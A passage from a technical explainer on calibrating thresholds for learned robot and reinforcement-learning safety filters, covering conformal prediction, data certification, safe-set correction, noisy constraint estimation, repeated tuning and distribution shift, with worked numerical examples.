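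This matters for *SEVI*'s validation set, in which half the runs are failures. If the best separation is judged by weighting the two error rates equally, and one run in 100 fails in actual use, then choosing that threshold amounts to counting one miss as as bad as 99 false alarms. That ratio may be about right when a miss means a damaged motherboard, but someone should choose it deliberately.

### Conformal calibration

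Conformal calibration lets a designer choose the miss rate and then calculates the threshold from recorded failures. Mootz and colleagues use it for the ball, with a permitted miss rate of 2%:

1. They train the network that scores danger and then leave it unchanged.
2. They take 598 new episodes that contain a hazard, and pick one hazard from each so that the examples are independent.
3. They score the 598 hazards and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
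4. They multiply 0.02 by 599 and round down, which gives 11, and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score.
5. The filter refuses any action with a score at or above the threshold.

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The filter misses the hazard only if its score is among the lowest 11, so the probability of a miss is 11/599, or 1.8%. This probability is the same even if the network is poor, although the filter will then block many more safe actions.

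The method needs more recorded failures to support a lower miss rate, at least 49 for a 2% rate and 999 for a 0.1% rate. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's threshold on 50 recorded spills, so about 2% is the lowest rate its data could support. A designer who wants a much lower rate would have to cause and record many more spills.

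The 2% is also an average over all the sets of 598 hazards that the researchers might have collected. About 35% of those sets would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 2%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stricter rule that uses the binomial distribution to choose which score becomes the threshold. To be 95% confident that this particular threshold misses at most 2% of hazards, the designer would use the 7th-lowest score instead of the 11th. The stricter rule causes a few more false alarms, but it is the better choice for a machine that people will calibrate only once.

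An overall miss rate can hide a much higher one for a particular hazard. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters that differed in how their networks processed the camera images. Each missed about 2% of hazards overall. One used a network trained only to predict what would happen next, which had discarded almost all information about the block. That filter missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, while the best filter missed 2.9%. Walls caused most hazards, so the overall rate stayed low. A designer can calibrate separately for each kind of hazard and use the strictest resulting threshold, provided there are enough examples of each kind.

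The guarantee also doesn't cover a whole episode, since a 2% miss rate per hazard gives an 18% chance of at least one miss over ten hazards. In tests with the planner, the best filter cut the share of episodes ending in a collision from 48% to 7%. The planner still reached 72% of reachable goals, the same as with no filter. The other two filters cut collisions slightly more but stopped the ball so often that it reached only 39% and 32% of its goals.

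Calibration can't correct a badly chosen definition of failure either, because it reproduces whatever definition was used to label the data. In *AnySafe* (2025), researchers calibrated one robot's filter on three data sets that used different distances to define a failure, and the unsafe area was a different size each time.

### Certifying the data an agent learns from

Some agents learn only from recorded episodes, so a designer may want to remove unsafe episodes before training. Haroon and Fleming score every episode with a network trained on comparisons of short clips, keep the episodes that score above a threshold, and train a policy to imitate them. Checking every episode by hand would be a lot of work, so they check 200 and test whether at most 25% of the selected episodes are unsafe.

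Haroon and Fleming start with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of scores. Suppose that leaves 300 of 2,000 episodes. About 30 of the 200 checked episodes should be among them, and say 4 of those 30 were unsafe, meaning they went over the cost budget. Haroon and Fleming then calculate the probability of finding 4 or fewer unsafe episodes among 30 if the selection were just barely unacceptable, with 76 unsafe episodes out of 300. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a finite pile without putting anything back, gives a probability of 8%. They accept a threshold if this probability is at most 10%, so the selection passes. With 5 unsafe episodes, the probability would be nearly 18% and the selection would fail.

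If the strictest threshold passes, they test the next one, which keeps more episodes, and continue until one fails. They then use the last threshold that passed. If the strictest threshold fails, they issue no certificate and use a cautious selection labelled as uncertified. Stopping at the first failure lets them run several tests on the same 200 episodes while keeping the overall chance of a false certificate at or below 10%. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the procedure with 2,000 fresh samples per setting, the highest rate of false certificates was 7.8%.

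The procedure is strict. To certify that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe, the tester in the example can find at most about 13% of the sample unsafe. A selection that is really 20% unsafe would fail about three times in four, even though it meets the 25% limit. The policies stayed within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, but only four tasks received a certificate.

A certificate is also less trustworthy when certificates are rare. The 10% limit applies to how often the procedure issues a false certificate, not to the share of its certificates that are false. On the Ant task, it certified fewer than 1% of samples, and all of those certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore suggest estimating how often the procedure would certify a given data set, then dividing 10% by that rate to get the maximum share of certificates that may be false. If it would certify half the time,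 that share is 20%. If it would certify 10% of the time or less, a certificate provides no assurance.

The guarantee covers the training data, not the agent, so the finished policy always needs its own test. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well below 25%, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even a policy trained only on safe Swimmer episodes averaged 36.8. Small errors in imitation can lead the robot into situations that the recordings don't contain. But on the four certified tasks, CDT stayed within budget in all 36 runs when Haroon and Fleming trained it on the selected episodes, including on two navigation tasks where no cost target had made it safe.

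### Correcting a learned safe set

A learned safe set needs a similar correction. A network gives each starting state a value, and any state with a value above zero is supposed to be safe if the machine follows its backup policy. Because the network makes mistakes, some unsafe states have positive values.

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) corrects this by raising the threshold. The designer samples starting states at random, simulates the backup policy from each, and notes which ones end in failure. The new threshold is the network's highest value for any starting state that led to failure. If that value is 0.4, only states with values above 0.4 count as safe.

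With 3,000 sampled states, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of all starting states are unsafe and still above the new threshold. If only a tenth of starting states are above the threshold, up to 1% of the states that the machine treats as safe could be unsafe. A designer who wants a guarantee about those states specifically should sample again from among them.

A single failure with a high value can shrink the safe set drastically. If most failures have values below 0.1 and one has a value of 3, the threshold rises to 3 and may exclude nearly everything. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives a guarantee that allows some failures among the samples. In the example, leaving five failures above the threshold would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.35% and might preserve most of the safe set. This is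 reasonable if the five failures are scattered, but if they all occur at the same doorway, the designer has found a fault and should fix it.

Even a very small share of states can matter if the machine visits them often. A robot that starts every shift at that doorway will meet the problem daily, although the doorway is a tiny part of the building. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) similarly points out that a conformal set contains a future sample with the promised probability but may differ greatly from the full set of reachable states. Sampling should therefore follow the machine's likely use, with extra samples where a failure would do the most damage. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) tries to reduce the number of simulations by choosing informative samples instead of drawing them all at random.

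### When the limit itself has to be estimated

So far the limit has been known and only the agent's behaviour has been uncertain. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study agents that receive only noisy readings of the limit. A car on an unfamiliar icy road is in a similar position, since it can estimate its grip only by driving.

Their algorithm, SPOT, averages recent readings and calculates a margin of error. Suppose the estimated cost limit is 25 with a margin of 5. A pessimistic agent uses 20, which is safe if the estimate is too high by no more than the margin. An optimistic agent uses 30, which allows more exploration and more violations. Zuo and He also propose a blend, such as three parts pessimistic to one part optimistic, which gives 22.5. (They write their constraints as minimums, so in their formulas the pessimistic choice adds the margin.)

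The margin shrinks slowly. For each action in each state, it is

√(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ) / N), but never more than H

where H is the length of an episode, N is the number of recent readings for that action, and m, S, A and T are the numbers of constraints, states, actions and episodes. δ is the permitted chance of error. Take one constraint, 100 states, 4 actions, 10-step episodes, 10,000 episodes and a 5% chance of error. The margin stays at its maximum of 10 until the agent has 82 readings for that action, and after 1,000 it is still 2.9.

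Zuo and He prove that the lost reward and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, whichever choice the agent makes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total violation is therefore about ten times as large, and the average violation per episode is about a tenth as large. The pessimistic version requires a policy that stays strictly within the pessimistic limit, and such a policy may not exist early on, when the margin is largest. Their measure of violation also lets an episode well within the limit cancel one that exceeds it.

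Old readings can also keep an outdated limit in use. If the window covers the latest half of all episodes and the road freezes at episode 10,000, the average includes readings from before the frost until episode 20,000. A designer who expects sudden changes needs a shorter window and has to accept a larger margin.

SPOT also needs a quantity it can measure. Sensors can measure a car's grip or the pressure at which a pump's seal starts to leak, but not how many injuries a warehouse should tolerate. People have to decide that, and pessimism about an estimate can't replace their decision. The proofs cover only small problems with finitely many states and actions, and Zuo and He leave deep reinforcement learning outside the paper's scope.

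### Tuning repeatedly on the same data

All these guarantees assume that the designer hasn't already used the test data to make choices. If a team tries 20 unacceptable agents, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing many pairs of thresholds on the same 100 runs has a similar effect, because the best-scoring pair partly fits the quirks of those runs and will usually score better on them than on new ones.

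*SEVI* kept the 100 validation runs separate from the final evaluation. Mootz and colleagues went further and fixed all models and settings before generating the last 1,000 of their 3,000 episodes, which they used for calibration and testing. This is the simplest remedy when new episodes are easy to generate. When they aren't, the team can divide the permitted error between the agents it plans to test. With 20 agents and a total error of 5%, each test is allowed 0.25%. Supporting a failure rate below 1% then takes 597 runs without a failure, only about twice the 299 needed when testing one agent.

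### Changed conditions

A threshold calibrated in one setting can miss many more hazards in another. Without recalibrating its threshold, *SEVI* changed the camera angles and the alignment of the block stack, moved the nut and the peg, and put unfamiliar objects and cables around the USB socket.

| Task | Unsafe runs detected, familiar conditions | Unsafe runs detected, changed conditions | Safe runs recognised, familiar conditions | Safe runs recognised, changed conditions |
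|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stack | 92% | 73% | 94% | 88% |
| Nut and peg | 66% | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| USB connector | 82% | 57% | 86% | 91% |

On the USB task, the share of unsafe runs that went undetected rose from 18% to 43%, despite an uncertainty threshold meant to catch unfamiliar situations. The arm also stopped unnecessarily less often, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the system had improved.

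The researchers also measured how far the network's internal features were from those in familiar runs. The distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar conditions and above 8.5 in changed ones. They used this measure only to describe the change, but a designer could treat a large distance as an alarm and stop relying on the calibration until somebody has collected new failures.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold during use instead. Their method, ACoFi, predicts how safe the next action is and subtracts a margin for error. One step later, it compares the prediction with an updated estimate. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin, the method becomes more cautious, and otherwise it relaxes slightly. With a permitted error rate of 20%, four good predictions offset the added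 caution from one bad one, so in the long run about a fifth of predictions can be bad.

The ACoFi paper compares its method with a fixed threshold, a comparison missing from Tomashevskiy's papers. In a Safety-Gymnasium task with a car and no filter, the agent spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. That fell to 140 steps with the fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at a 20% error rate. The backup policy was in control for about the same number of steps with either kind of threshold, so ACoFi's advantage didn't come just from intervening more. But both filters made the car much worse at its task, reducing the goals it reached per run from 5.9 to about 1.2.

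On a simpler driving task, ACoFi used the backup policy for about 22 steps per run in familiar conditions, compared with 10 for the fixed threshold. A stricter fixed threshold might have done as well as ACoFi on this task.

A bigger weakness is that the network being corrected also supplies the estimates used to measure its errors. Huriot and colleagues count steps on which the learned safety value is too low, rather than collisions. If the network fails to recognise an obstacle, its prediction and the updated estimate can agree while the car drives into it. The guarantee also covers only a long-run average. With a starting rate of 20% and their usual rate of adjustment, the share of bad predictions can be as high as 21.7% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 100 steps. Adapting to measured contacts or braking distances would give a more meaningful guarantee where the machine can measure them without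 causing damage.

### When applying the threshold changes the policy's behaviour

Using a threshold also changes the situations it is applied to. As with the safety critics described earlier, further training can take the robot into situations that were rare in the data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that, as a result, a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the data. Even without further training, the filter changes which states come next by replacing some of the robot's actions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that this may break the assumption behind its guarantee.

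One remedy is to add a margin for the next policy update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calculates a safe distance for the current policy and adds the most that the update could change the error. If the current policy needs 2 m and the update can add at most 0.5 m to the error, the next policy starts with 2.5 m. The engineers then collect new data and recalculate the distance. This works well for small updates, but the engineers have to know the 0.5 m limit before the update, and a large update may need a margin so wide that the robot can't move.

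Alternatively, engineers can give more weight to the old runs that the new policy is more likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate, which has limited the use of these methods in practice. One reason is that small differences between the policies multiply over the course of a run. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of the 100 actions in a recorded run, that run's weight goes up by a factor of nearly 14,000, and a few runs can determine the threshold.

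The most dependable remedy is to freeze the policy and the filter together, calibrate the threshold on new runs of the combined system, and test it on a separate set. Changing either the policy or the filter later means repeating the calibration and the test. The new runs don't show what a blocked action would have done, so engineers can count the hazards the filter missed but not its unnecessary interventions. In a simulator, they can replay each blocked action with the filter off. On a physical robot, they can let a few blocked actions go ahead at low speed with padding in place, if they would accept the worst outcome.
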